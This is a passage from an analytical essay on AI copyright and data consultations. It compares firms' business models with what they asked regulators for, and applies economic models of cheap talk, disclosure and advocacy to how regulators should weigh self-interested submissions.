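If a firm's source of income explains what it asks for, firms that earn money in the same way should ask regulators for similar things. Researchers have coded thousands of submissions to AI consultations, but they grouped respondents by sector, size or type of organisation, not by business model. Their results are good evidence that technology companies and copyright owners want different things. They don't explain why OpenAI and Google, which both sell chatbots, asked the UK government for different rules.

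### What the studies measured

Tallberg and colleagues found that firms wanted laxer rules than other groups did. They also compared the 52 technology companies among their 201 business respondents with the other businesses. On average, the technology companies rated the importance of mandatory requirements at 4.06 out of 5 and the other businesses rated it at 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). The technology companies also seemed about 0.4 points less worried about AI, but the evidence for that gap was weak.

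There may be real differences between firms that the survey didn't capture. Nearly everyone chose high scores, with an average of 4.5 across all groups, which left little room for firms to differ. The survey's six requirements included the quality of training data but not payment for it, the issue on which a lab and a newspaper group would disagree most. Tallberg and colleagues suggested that later research look at narrower types of firm.

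Other researchers have used language models to read the submissions themselves. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested how reliable this method is. They used a model to rate 348 submissions to the EU's consultations on the AI Act from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability, then compared the ratings with the respondents' own survey answers. The model gave almost identical scores on five separate runs, but the scores barely correlated with the survey answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

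Business associations sounded about one point more worried in their texts than in their survey answers. A public text also reaches customers and investors, who may like to see a firm taking risks seriously. The comparison is imperfect because the model scored how prominently a text expressed concern, while the survey asked how strong the concern was. It is also easier to detect with a model whether a firm wants an opt-out, since the firm usually says so.

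Carvão and colleagues used Google's Gemini to classify the 10,068 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, after checking it against OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini put each respondent into one of three groups (Big Tech, "Small Tech" or civil society) and gave each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. The two models' classifications matched for about 99% of the groups and 85% of the worldviews. Carvão and colleagues set aside 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from Big Tech, 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from civil society.

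The civil society group is too mixed to show much about commercial interests. It includes individuals, universities, companies outside technology such as PepsiCo, and all trade associations. The Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software, is therefore grouped with EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties. Most of the group were private individuals. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted only about 755 comments from organisations of any kind, so organisations probably wrote about one in twenty of the civil society comments.

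The worldview labels reflect a firm's arguments better than its requests. The researchers told the model to prefer "Public Interest AI" for comments that focused on consent or fairness to creators, and "National Security Hawk" for those that emphasised American leadership in a global race. So a picture agency that wanted labs to pay would probably share a label with civil rights groups, and a lab that wanted free training data in order to beat China would probably share one with a defence contractor.

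Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely, and this part of their study is more informative about business models. Long-established suppliers to businesses, such as IBM and Microsoft, stressed trust and voluntary standards, while OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed and few rules. That makes commercial sense, because a company that sells to banks and hospitals needs them to trust its products. But the researchers did not state in advance what they expected each kind of firm to want, and some firms did not fit the pattern. Google, like IBM, was among the advocates of responsible AI, and Anthropic, a frontier lab like OpenAI, wanted the government to require national security tests if there was evidence of critical risks.

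In *Whose Voice Counts*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) analysed the topics in the same White House comments and found that the final plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. They too compared broad groups, such as academia, individuals and the private sector.

In *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments*, Gupta and Ilin used a language model to classify comments submitted to the Copyright Office's consultation as positive, neutral or negative about AI, and a person then reviewed the results. Among the 583 comments that came with detailed documents, 75% of those from content creators were negative, compared with 21.4% of those from technology companies.

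Whether a firm sells AI products is a poor guide to its position on licensing. Getty Images sells an AI image generator and still wants labs to ask permission before copying its pictures. Gupta and Ilin found that 39% of the 242 detailed comments on fair use argued against applying it to training, and they took this as a sign of broad support for fair use. That overstates the support, because the other 61% probably include comments that took no side. Both work for Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, and Ilin specialises in intellectual property and antitrust matters.

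Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) comes closer to sorting respondents by source of income. It used a language model to code all 432 responses that the European Commission had received by 25 June 2026 to its call for evidence on copyright reform. It divided the 241 responses from rights holders into 93 from large companies, 86 from collecting societies, 46 from organisations of individual creators and 16 from mixed coalitions. It kept the 33 responses from AI and technology companies in one group. Of these, 19 favoured leaving the EU's data mining exception unchanged and nine favoured clarifying it.

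Open Future has an interest of its own. The think tank had filed a response asking for a levy on AI companies, and its analysis concludes that only proposals of this kind meet both of the Commission's aims of paying creators and giving developers easier access to data. The counts are more trustworthy than that conclusion because anyone can check them against the responses, which the Commission published. Even so, Open Future advises reading the counts as orders of magnitude.

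Research on financial regulation shows what a better study would look like. *Comments that Count* compares public companies' letters to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with the companies' characteristics. It finds that firms that sided with managers often had weaker governance. The same method would work for AI if a researcher recorded how much of each firm's revenue came from selling models, content or data before reading its submission. Finding enough firms would be difficult. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted only 30 firms among 326 comments on open-weight models, so dividing them into seven business types would leave about four in each.

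### How thirteen firms compare with the predictions

A rough comparison by hand is still possible. In the table below, a firm scores a hit if its main request fits the earlier prediction for its type of business and a miss if the request contradicts it. A case is unclear if the firm's interests conflict or it said little about the subject. The last column applies a much simpler rule, that technology companies oppose a duty to license training data and content owners want one.

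| Firm | Type | Main request | Business model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab without platform data | UK data mining exception with no opt-out | Hit | Hit |
| Anthropic | Lab without platform data | The same UK exception; fair use in the US | Hit | Hit |
| Google | Lab with platform data | Free training on the open web, with an opt-out | Hit | Hit |
| Microsoft | Lab with platform data | Fair use, with opt-outs that treat developers alike | Hit | Hit |
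| Meta | Lab with platform data | An end to the EU's opt-out | Miss | Hit |
| Stability AI | Open-weight lab | Fair use, with respect for opt-outs | Hit | Hit |
| Mistral | Open-weight lab | A levy on AI revenue to pay for training | Miss | Miss |
| Getty Images | Rights holder and data seller | No opt-out system; no fair use for competing products | Hit | Hit |
| RELX | Rights holder that sells AI tools | UK exception with an opt-out and a published list of content | Unclear | Miss |
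| Adobe | Software firm with a picture library and image generator | UK exception with an opt-out | Miss | Hit |
| Copyright Clearance Center | Seller of licences | Opt-in, with voluntary licences | Hit | Hit |
| Rightsify | Licensed-data seller | Opt-in and no compulsory collective licensing, through its trade alliance | Hit | Hit |
| Scale AI | Labelling and evaluation firm | Public money for labelled data; tests of models the government uses | Unclear | No prediction |

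The business-model predictions were right in eight cases, wrong in three and unclear in two. The simple rule was right in ten and wrong in two, so the details of a firm's business aren't needed if the aim is only to predict which side it will take on licensing.

The comparison is a little unfair to the business-model predictions, because they cover more. Business models correctly predicted that Google would accept an opt-out that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected, and that sellers of licensed data would oppose a statutory licence that would pay creators. The simple rule gives no reason to expect either. But the extra detail also led to the wrong predictions about Meta and Adobe.

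Meta's position is the strongest evidence against the idea that a lab with its own platform finds an opt-out easier to accept. Google's position in the UK had suggested such a link. But according to Open Future, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took the hardest line of any technology company in 2026 and argued that copyright owners should have no opt-out at all. A platform helps a company get consent from its own users, but most of the publishers and artists who opt out of AI training are not contributing their work to Facebook. Google probably accepted an opt-out more because fewer news sites were blocking its crawler and it had already built an opt-out system.

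Both methods mispredicted the position of Mistral, a French lab that releases many of its models as open weights. Mistral proposed that AI companies pay a statutory levy on their commercial revenue for the material they use in the main stage of training, and buy licences for later uses. This does not fit the explanation that a firm is trying to raise its rivals' costs, which requires a mostly fixed cost and opposition from smaller developers. A levy on revenue rises and falls with sales, and France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, also asked the Commission to look at compulsory payment in exchange for a data mining exception with no opt-out.

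Mistral may prefer a levy to private licensing deals, which richer competitors can more easily afford. With invented numbers, a 1% levy on revenue would cost €5 million a year for a lab with annual revenue of €500 million and €200 million for a lab with €20 billion, though both would get access to much the same web pages. This is a plausible commercial reason, but nobody used Mistral's business to predict its position beforehand, so this explanation doesn't count as a successful prediction.

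Several scores depend on how one classifies the firm. Meta was also an open-weight lab for most of this period, and classifying it as one would turn its miss into a hit, because the prediction for those labs was "opt-out at most". Adobe would be a hit if it counted as a lab, and RELX would be a miss if it counted only as a publisher. Depending on these classifications, the result ranges from eight hits and four misses to ten hits and one miss. Tran and colleagues found that business comments contain less evidence than other groups' comments of the same length, so submissions don't always help to settle such questions.

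The sample is also small enough that a coin toss would get at least eight of eleven cases right about 11% of the time. The thirteen firms are not independent either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI account for five of the eight correct predictions. Rights holders were suing all five when the companies wrote to the Copyright Office, so litigation would have predicted their positions equally well. Most firms had also made their views public before anyone wrote the predictions down. A stricter test would use a scorer who did not know which firm had sent which submission.

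The EU's 2026 consultation gives a larger sample of rights holders, and their answers only partly fit the prediction that they would want an opt-in rule. 95 of them, including the international bodies for collecting societies, record companies and film studios, were willing to keep the EU's opt-out if it became easier to enforce. Only 72 submissions from all groups were in favour of taking AI training out of the exception altogether, which would amount to opt-in. In the US and the UK, where an opt-out would have been new, rights holders mostly opposed it. In the EU it was already law, and many may have thought that improving it was the most they could get. A good prediction therefore has to account for existing law as well as the firm's interests.

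The consultation partly supports the prediction that large and small rights holders would disagree about collective licensing. As predicted, the 125 submissions that put direct deals with labs first were typically from large rights holders. But organisations of creators and performers mostly asked for a right to give consent first, rather than for a collective scheme. Collective licensing had 76 supporters, who probably included many of the 86 collecting societies that would run it. In the UK, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) welcomed the strong support for licensing in the government's consultation while it prepared to launch a collective licence for AI training in 2026.

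### Do labs apply the same rule to their own output?

Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. For example, a company might send a million questions to ChatGPT and use the replies to train its own chatbot. The lab that made the original model is then in the same position as a newspaper or novelist whose work others are copying.

The labs that sell access to their models don't want competitors to distill them, which means training other models on their output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' output to build competing systems. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had distilled its models. By July 2026 OpenAI was warning US policymakers about distillation, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, was describing Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual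 property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Axios points out that, if US officials' allegations are right, Chinese developers used American models to build comparable systems at lower cost, then released subsidised versions in Western markets to compete with American labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the US did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own.

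The labs' arguments about books are awkward for them when they object to distillation. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Copyright Office that a model learns patterns from a text, that nobody owns those patterns, and that the model does not take the author's expression. A distilled model also learns patterns from text. The Copyright Office has also concluded that material generated entirely by AI has no copyright, so ChatGPT's answers generally have less protection than a novel.

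A lab can object to distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on its model's answers, and defend scraping without contradicting itself about the law. Customers agree to a contract when they open an account, and distillation breaks it, whereas a crawler that copies a public web page has usually agreed to nothing. This difference matters in US courts, where Bright Data defeated Meta's claim partly because it had copied public pages without logging in.

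The reply shows that distillation can be a breach of contract, but not that it is theft. It also doesn't apply to someone who never had an account and trains on ChatGPT answers that other people have posted online. Many websites have terms that forbid copying for AI training, and a lab that cares about keeping promises would at least have to consider whether those terms bind its crawlers. The pirated books that Anthropic and Meta downloaded raise a simpler problem, because nobody with the right to offer them had done so on any terms.

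Some labs are more consistent than others. In the UK, OpenAI asked for an exception that would have left copyright owners no way to object to training, although its own terms restrict training on its output. Google asked to use the open web for free but accepted that owners could refuse. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes its search results, and accused it of bypassing Google's technical protections. Google was asking SerpApi to respect its refusals, much as it had offered to respect those of website owners.

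Open-weight labs have been more relaxed about distillation. Meta's Llama licence forbade people to use the models' output to improve competing models until July 2024, when Meta began to allow it if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 on terms that let anyone distil it. A company that lets people run a model on their own computers can't see what they do with the output, so it gives up little by permitting distillation. DeepSeek was also catching up with American labs and stood to gain if all labs could learn from each other's models. The few cases available fit the business-model explanation well, and the simple rule about licensing would not have predicted them.

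The US government has taken a similar pair of positions. While Greer was calling distillation theft, government lawyers told a court that training on copyrighted works was extraordinarily transformative and that restricting it could let China overtake the United States, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026). The position on copyright would help American labs by keeping their training data cheap, and the position on distillation would help them by making their models harder to copy.

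Restrictions on distillation would also help closed labs against open ones. Axios reports that advocates of open models fear such rules could restrict open-weight models in general, including those whose developers never used distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules for open models could turn into regulatory capture. OpenAI told Axios that the progress of Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI could also be right about the copying, since firms often stand to gain commercially from having real grievances addressed.

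### Firms that changed their position

Studying a firm that changes how it makes money is a better test than comparing different firms, because the firm's history, lawyers and country usually stay the same. If its source of income influences its position, its requests should change afterwards.

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest example of a firm's position matching its commercial interests. Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought it in March 2025. In June, X banned developers from training large AI models on its posts. In July, xAI declined to sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, which would have committed it to respect other websites' opt-outs. X had already banned scraping without permission in 2023, so the purchase may not fully explain the June rule. But that rule was specifically about AI training, and it came within three months of the purchase.

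Meta has become more cautious about releasing open weights. In 2024 it told NTIA that openness made models safer, but also admitted that rising costs might make it bad business to give them away. In June 2025 it invested in Scale AI and began building a new laboratory to develop "superintelligence". The next month Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He cited safety, but Meta's earlier comments on cost would also have predicted a change at this point.

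OpenAI's views on regulation changed too, but it is harder to say why. In 2023 it supported licences for the most capable future models. By March 2025 it was warning the White House against "layers of laws and bureaucracy" and asking for federal rules to override state ones. Its revenue had grown enormously, so a licensing system would have cost it more. But there was also a new administration, which had asked for advice on removing barriers to AI, and that discouraged proposals for licences. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a safety bill in Massachusetts that was weaker than the version Anthropic had supported a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. The two labs sell much the same products, so the way they make money doesn't explain this difference.

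Sometimes a firm changes its position because the proposal has changed. In 2024 Anthropic raised concerns about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models. After legislators softened it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". This account comes from *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Anthropic's business was much the same throughout, so a researcher who compared only the company's first and last letters would have mistaken the effect of the amendments for a change in the company's views.

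Labs' positions on copyright have barely changed, even when their businesses have. OpenAI signed licences with several large news organisations between 2023 and 2025 and still told the UK government that compulsory licences would slow AI development. This counts against the idea that large labs support licensing to raise rivals' costs, since a lab that had already paid might be expected to want its competitors to pay too. In 2023 Microsoft held that training did not reduce the value of a work. In 2026 it said it was not yet clear whether the European Commission had identified "concrete and widespread harm", according to Piracy Monitor's *2026 review of EC’s Copyright Directive*, which takes the anti-piracy side.

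The AI music companies Suno and Udio could provide a sharper test in the next consultation. Both told US courts in 2024 that training on recordings without permission was fair use, and both have since signed licences with record companies for new products. If the cost of a licence explains a firm's position, they should now be more willing to support a rule that requires their competitors to pay for licences too.

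## What can a regulator learn from a submission it knows to be self-interested?

An official who knows how a lab earns its money can usually guess which side it will take on licensing, and so learns very little from its position. But the lab may know things the official needs to know, such as what licences cost or how much worse a model is without scraped data. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of their models either let people say whatever they like or let them hide facts but not lie about them. Submissions contain both kinds of statement, since a regulator can check a signed contract but not a forecast that a rule will ruin an industry.

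### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when they are free to make and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows a figure that a decision maker needs, but who would prefer a somewhat different decision from the one the decision maker would choose. It finds that the adviser reveals only the range the figure falls in, not the exact figure. The decision maker can expect to learn more when the two sides want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such ranges exist, but showed that the theorem is correct.

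Suppose a government plans to require licences and will give labs time to prepare. A lab knows how many weeks it needs, but the government knows only that the number is between 0 and 100. The government wants to grant exactly the time the lab needs. The lab would like ten weeks more than that, but no longer, because its customers want the law settled.

If the government believed exact figures, a lab that needed 40 weeks would ask for 50. The government would learn to subtract ten, and the lab would then ask for 60. The government can still learn from a vaguer message. The lab says only whether it needs more or less than 30 weeks, and the government grants 65 weeks for more or 15 for less, the middle of each range (30 to 100 and 0 to 30). A lab that needs 20 weeks would like 30, and it has no reason to exaggerate, because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

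A lab that wanted only two extra weeks could credibly place itself in one of five ranges: 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 or 64–100 weeks. The ranges widen towards the top because the lab is tempted to exaggerate. If it wanted 25 or more extra weeks, the government would learn nothing from its submission.

A lab would rather pay nothing for training data, whatever the true cost of licensing. a16z invests in AI start-ups, so it would want officials to believe that the cost is high whether or not it is. Its figure of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year for royalties therefore deserves little weight.

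The same lab can be more believable on another question. A lab and a regulator both lose if someone plants harmful text in training data, so a private warning from the lab that a particular website contains such text is probably sincere. But if the lab says publishing its sources would help attackers, the regulator has to remember that the lab has other reasons not to publish them.

### How far a predictable claim should move an opinion

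Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a regulator should change its mind after reading a claim. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if the claim is true ÷ chance of the message if it is false)

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that licensed training is workable, meaning that labs could train good general-purpose models entirely on licensed data. All the figures here are invented. A lab that doesn't want to buy licences writes that licensed training is unworkable. The regulator estimates that such a lab would write this 99% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, and would otherwise concede that licensed training is workable.

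In 1,000 cases like this, licensed training would be workable in 700, and the lab would claim it was unworkable in 630 of them. It would be unworkable in the other 300, and the lab would say so in 297. The regulator would read 927 denials, of which 297, or 32%, would be correct. The lab's denial raises the probability of "unworkable" from 30% to only 32%. Five labs making the same denial independently would raise it to 41%, but labs that share lawyers and trade associations are not independent.

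A concession is rarer, and the regulator learns far more from it. The lab would concede in 70 of the 700 workable cases and in three of the 300 unworkable ones, so a concession raises the probability of "workable" from 70% to 96%. This is a statement against interest, a claim that would cost its maker money if the regulator acted on it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes this argument about foreign policy: an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

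A company that sells licensed data is biased the other way. Suppose it would call licensed training workable 95% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Its assurance then raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that licensed training is workable to only 73%. If the regulator reads both submissions, and the lab and the seller have each taken the expected side, its estimate ends up at about 72%, almost exactly where it started.

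Only some concessions could change the regulator's decision. Suppose it will require licences if it thinks licensed training is more likely than not to be workable. It would still put that probability at 68% after the lab's denial, and at 96% after a concession from the lab, so it would require licences either way. But if the data seller admitted that licensed training was unworkable, the regulator would raise the probability that it is unworkable to 63% and drop the rule. Calvert showed in 1985 that, under certain conditions, a rational decision maker should favour advisers who share its own leanings, even if their advice is no easier to get. In this example, a regulator that leans towards licensing can learn most by asking the data seller about the weaknesses of licensing.

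The accuracy of this calculation depends on the regulator's guesses about how each firm behaves. If the lab would deny that licensed training was workable in only 50% of the cases where it was workable, rather than 90%, its denial would raise the probability that licensed training is unworkable to 46%. Records of past consultations are of limited help with these guesses, because they show more clearly which rules firms asked for than how often the firms' factual claims were true.

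A regulator can also misjudge a firm's interest. A lab that already holds licences might gain from a rule that makes smaller competitors buy them too. Suppose the lab would call licensed training workable 60% of the time if that were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Its apparent concession then raises the regulator's confidence that licensed training is workable only from 70% to 74%, about as much as the data seller's assurance does.

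### Why copies of one letter count as nearly one

Suppose the data seller turns its submission into a template, and twenty of its suppliers send copies. The regulator should stay at 73%. The suppliers know nothing about model training that the seller did not put in the letter, and about as many would have signed whether the seller was right or wrong, so each copy has a ratio of about 1. An official who treated each copy as separate evidence would apply the seller's ratio twenty times and wrongly conclude that licensed training was almost 99% certain to be workable.

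Copies of a campaign's template letter provide a little evidence, because some people may refuse to sign a letter that contradicts their own experience. If a campaign sent its template to 4,000 illustrators and 3,000 signed, an official could learn something from the 1,000 who did not, but officials usually know only how many signed. Signers may also add new firsthand evidence, such as the name of a client who replaced them with an image generator.

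The number of identical submissions shows how many people care enough to write, which an elected government may reasonably take into account. But people can care deeply about licensing without knowing whether a chatbot trained only on licensed data would work.

### What a firm's silence reveals

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a "persuasion game" and gave a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one example. In the model, a salesman has several pieces of information about a product, which he can report precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he can't report anything false. The buyer knows that he earns more if she buys more. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up telling her everything relevant to her decision.

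Suppose five labs have signed licences that cost £10m, £20m, £30m, £40m and £50m a year. The regulator knows these prices but not which lab pays which, and every lab wants it to think that licences are expensive. The £50m lab shows its contract. The regulator then estimates that the other four pay £25m on average, so the £30m and £40m labs benefit from showing theirs. That lowers the estimate for the last two to £15m, so the £20m lab shows its contract too. Only the £10m lab stays silent, and the regulator can infer its price.

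Milgrom's proof is more general but short. The salesman can always choose to show everything, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands his motives cannot overrate products on average. If she never underrates a product and doesn't overrate them on average, she never overrates one either. She judges correctly by assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be.

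A sceptical buyer reads vague statements in the worst way they allow. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she may conclude that it only just meets it. When Anthropic told the Copyright Office that some of its training data came from the public internet, a sceptic would have wondered why the description was so broad, since a lab that had used no pirate libraries could have said so in one sentence.

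Officials also have limited time, and Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that every fact he left out is no better than the worst one he showed. Suppose a lab has run twenty tests of how often its model repeats its training text, and the regulator has asked for three. If the lab reports rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, the regulator should assume that the other seventeen were 0.3% or higher. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer should ask which other comparisons he could have shown her.

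### When the regulator doesn't know what firms know

All of this depends on the buyer being able to tell that the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes this to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The regulator in the earlier example gives licensed training a 70% chance of being workable. Suppose the lab may have run a test that settled the question, and would publish the result only if it showed that licensed training was unworkable. The lab publishes nothing. If the regulator is certain that the lab ran the test, it can conclude that licensed training is workable. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab ran the test, the silence raises its estimate to 82%. If it thinks there is a 10% chance, the silence raises its estimate only to 72%, which makes it about as informative as the predictable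 submissions.

When OpenAI left the UK government's question about licence prices blank, a sceptic would have inferred that the prices were too low to help its case. That inference would be much weaker if OpenAI's contracts required secrecy. In the White House consultation, officials could infer almost nothing from missing prices, because they had asked firms not to send confidential information.

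Scepticism can also give firms a reason to avoid finding things out. A lab that has never tested a model trained on licensed data has no result to hide, and one that keeps poor records of its sources can honestly say it doesn't know whether it used a particular book. If regulators draw conclusions only from information that firms are known to have, they will judge the firms with the best records most harshly.

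Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition between parties to learn those facts. For a decision maker who lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because almost any relevant fact then suits one of them, who has reason to disclose it, and the decision maker doesn't have to work out what the other is hiding.

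A regulator can learn from one side what the other has no reason to disclose, as the ICO did before it changed its mind about scraping. Labs had no reason to tell it about the market for licensed data, but publishers did. But opponents can reveal only what they know. Publishers told the Copyright Office about Books3 because Meta had disclosed using it, but they could not have told it about Anthropic's pirated library, which came to light through a lawsuit.

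### Paying each side to look for evidence

In the cases so far, the firms already have the facts. Often somebody has to find them, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why it can then be better to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. They assume that an employer cannot specify in advance what will count as good evidence, and so can pay only according to the final decision.

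Suppose a government asks one official to look for evidence for stronger copyright and for weaker copyright. Each search takes £10,000 worth of effort and has a 60% chance of finding something convincing. If the government has evidence for only one side, it changes the law in that direction. Otherwise it leaves the law alone. It pays the official a bonus only if the law changes.

An official who searches on one side has a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides cuts the chance to 48%, because two convincing findings cancel out, so no bonus, however large, would make the official do the second search. An official who could hide findings might search on both sides, but would then have a reason to hide one.

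Having one advocate for each side removes the difficulty. An advocate wins if it finds evidence and its opponent does not, which happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of about £42,000 is enough to make a £10,000 search worthwhile. In a consultation the government doesn't need to pay this bonus, because labs save licence fees if they win and publishers collect those fees if they win.

Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their side, as the ICO found when developers offered it few details of their costs. This can lead a government to keep the existing law for poor reasons. If a lab conceals evidence that licensed training works, and publishers have looked for such evidence without success, officials see none and change nothing. The UK government cited gaps in the evidence when it dropped its preferred copyright option. Some of those gaps may have existed because one side or the other chose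 not to submit what it knew.

The system also favours whoever can afford to fund more studies. Suppose each study has a 10% chance of producing something useful to the side that pays for it. A lab that funds twenty studies then has an 88% chance of finding something useful, compared with 10% for a charity that funds one. The regulator would probably receive evidence from the lab and nothing from the charity, even if the truth favoured neither. To interpret the lab's study properly, officials would need to know about the other nineteen.

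Hearing from more firms on the same side does not necessarily help a regulator learn more. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator deciding whether to approve an innovation that only its developers understand. In the model, competition among the developers makes it harder for the regulator to learn what they know. As the number of developers grows, the regulator becomes less likely to approve the innovation, even though its expected benefit also grows.

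In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed adviser who shares the leader's aims, or both. Sometimes the leader does best to consult only the biased adviser, because excluding the other keeps the biased one truthful. A regulator can't do this in a public consultation, which is open to everyone. It can meet a lab privately, as the ICO did, but then publishers can't contradict what the lab says.

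### Facts that neither side wants known

Labs and the companies that sell them licences disagree about price, so each has a reason to expose the other's weak claims about it, but much less reason to expose facts that would embarrass them both.

Suppose a newspaper group is selling its archive to a lab, and the archive includes old court reports that name victims of crime. If the public found out, the group might lose the sale and the lab might lose the data. They could argue about the price in their submissions without either mentioning the victims. A regulator reading the submissions might wrongly conclude that it had all the important facts.

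| Fact | Does a lab want it known? | Does a licence seller? | How a regulator would probably find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences cost more than small developers can pay | Yes | No | From labs |
| A good model needs only licensed data | No | Yes | From sellers, if they can test it |
| A lab trained on pirated books | No | Yes | From sellers, if they discover it |
| A licensed archive contains private medical details | No | No | From its own inquiries or the people affected |
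| A lab's filter missed papers on making viruses more dangerous | No | It has little reason to care | From its own inquiries or independent auditors |

Lefebvre and Martimort note in their work on how interest groups form that economists disagree about how well lobbying represents diverse interests. The advocates model offers one explanation for who stays out of consultations on training data. A search that costs £10,000 is worthwhile for a publisher that might earn millions from licences but not for a mother whose old forum post is in a training set, even if a few million people like her have more at stake in total than the publisher. Many of these people don't know that a lab has their data.

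The list of websites in the EU's public summary is a compromise between copyright owners and labs. It doesn't help a safety auditor check a lab's filter, and neither side had a commercial reason to ask for anything that would.

Firms sometimes invoke the interests of people missing from the consultation. Labs cite safety research when they ask for free access to data, and publishers cite privacy when they ask for limits on scraping. These arguments may be right, but a regulator should check whether a firm still makes them when they would cost it money. The DMLA, for example, insisted on consent from copyright owners but not always from the people in its members' pictures.

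Campaign groups fill part of the gap, as Mozilla and Open Future did over the EU's training-data summary. Public bodies can also be advocates. The ICO, which neither sells content licences nor trains models, supported greater transparency in the UK's copyright consultation.

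## How can regulators discount self-interest in practice?

Self-interested submissions matter mainly if they influence officials. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules. It found that agencies tended to move their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, and did not appear to do the same for other commenters. Early studies of US rulemaking, by contrast, had found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters.

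A firm whose name appears throughout a final rule may have had little effect on it. In Love's study of US rules, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues, researchers who used software to compare commenters' requests with the final rules found at most a weak link between the two.

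The two results are compatible, because the Yackees asked which direction a rule changed and Love asked whether a particular citation accompanied a change. Both looked at proposed rules, and an agency has usually settled most of the text by the time it proposes one. The AI data consultations mostly came earlier, when officials had committed to less. The ICO, for example, changed its view of whether scraping was necessary after reading publishers' submissions.

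A policy can also match a firm's request without the firm having caused it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a standard for proving that an industry has captured a regulator. The accuser must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry pursued this shift effectively enough to explain it. Scale AI's boast that the AI Action Plan closely reflected its recommendations meets none of these tests. Since capture is hard to prove afterwards, it makes more sense to design consultations that are harder to distort.

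### What evidence firms supply

If information capture, as Wagner describes it, happened through public comments on AI, one would expect business comments to contain the most evidence.

Tran and colleagues found the opposite in the 2,664 comments they studied. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared commenters while holding comment length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited 2.1 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

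Citation counts are a crude measure of evidence. An engineer who explains how her own company filters its data has nothing to cite but may be the best source available. The study could not show what each citation was meant to prove, and it did not cover lobbying or private meetings. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms did, so firms may be leaving the legal argument to their associations. If so, an official who judged the industry's case from the firms' comments alone would underestimate it.

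Citations to a commenter's own work deserve separate attention. In the analysis by Tran and colleagues, 38 commenters, 5% of those in this part of the analysis, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade bodies. Of the research works universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures, from the paper's own table, do not support the claim in its discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research. However, about 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which no journal or conference had yet reviewed, compared with about 39% for universities.

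Officials can use self-citation to decide which sources to check first. It is not proof of bias, since a lab may be the only organisation that has tested its own model. Because self-citation is concentrated, checking a few dozen organisations would cover most of the problem.

### Finding out who paid

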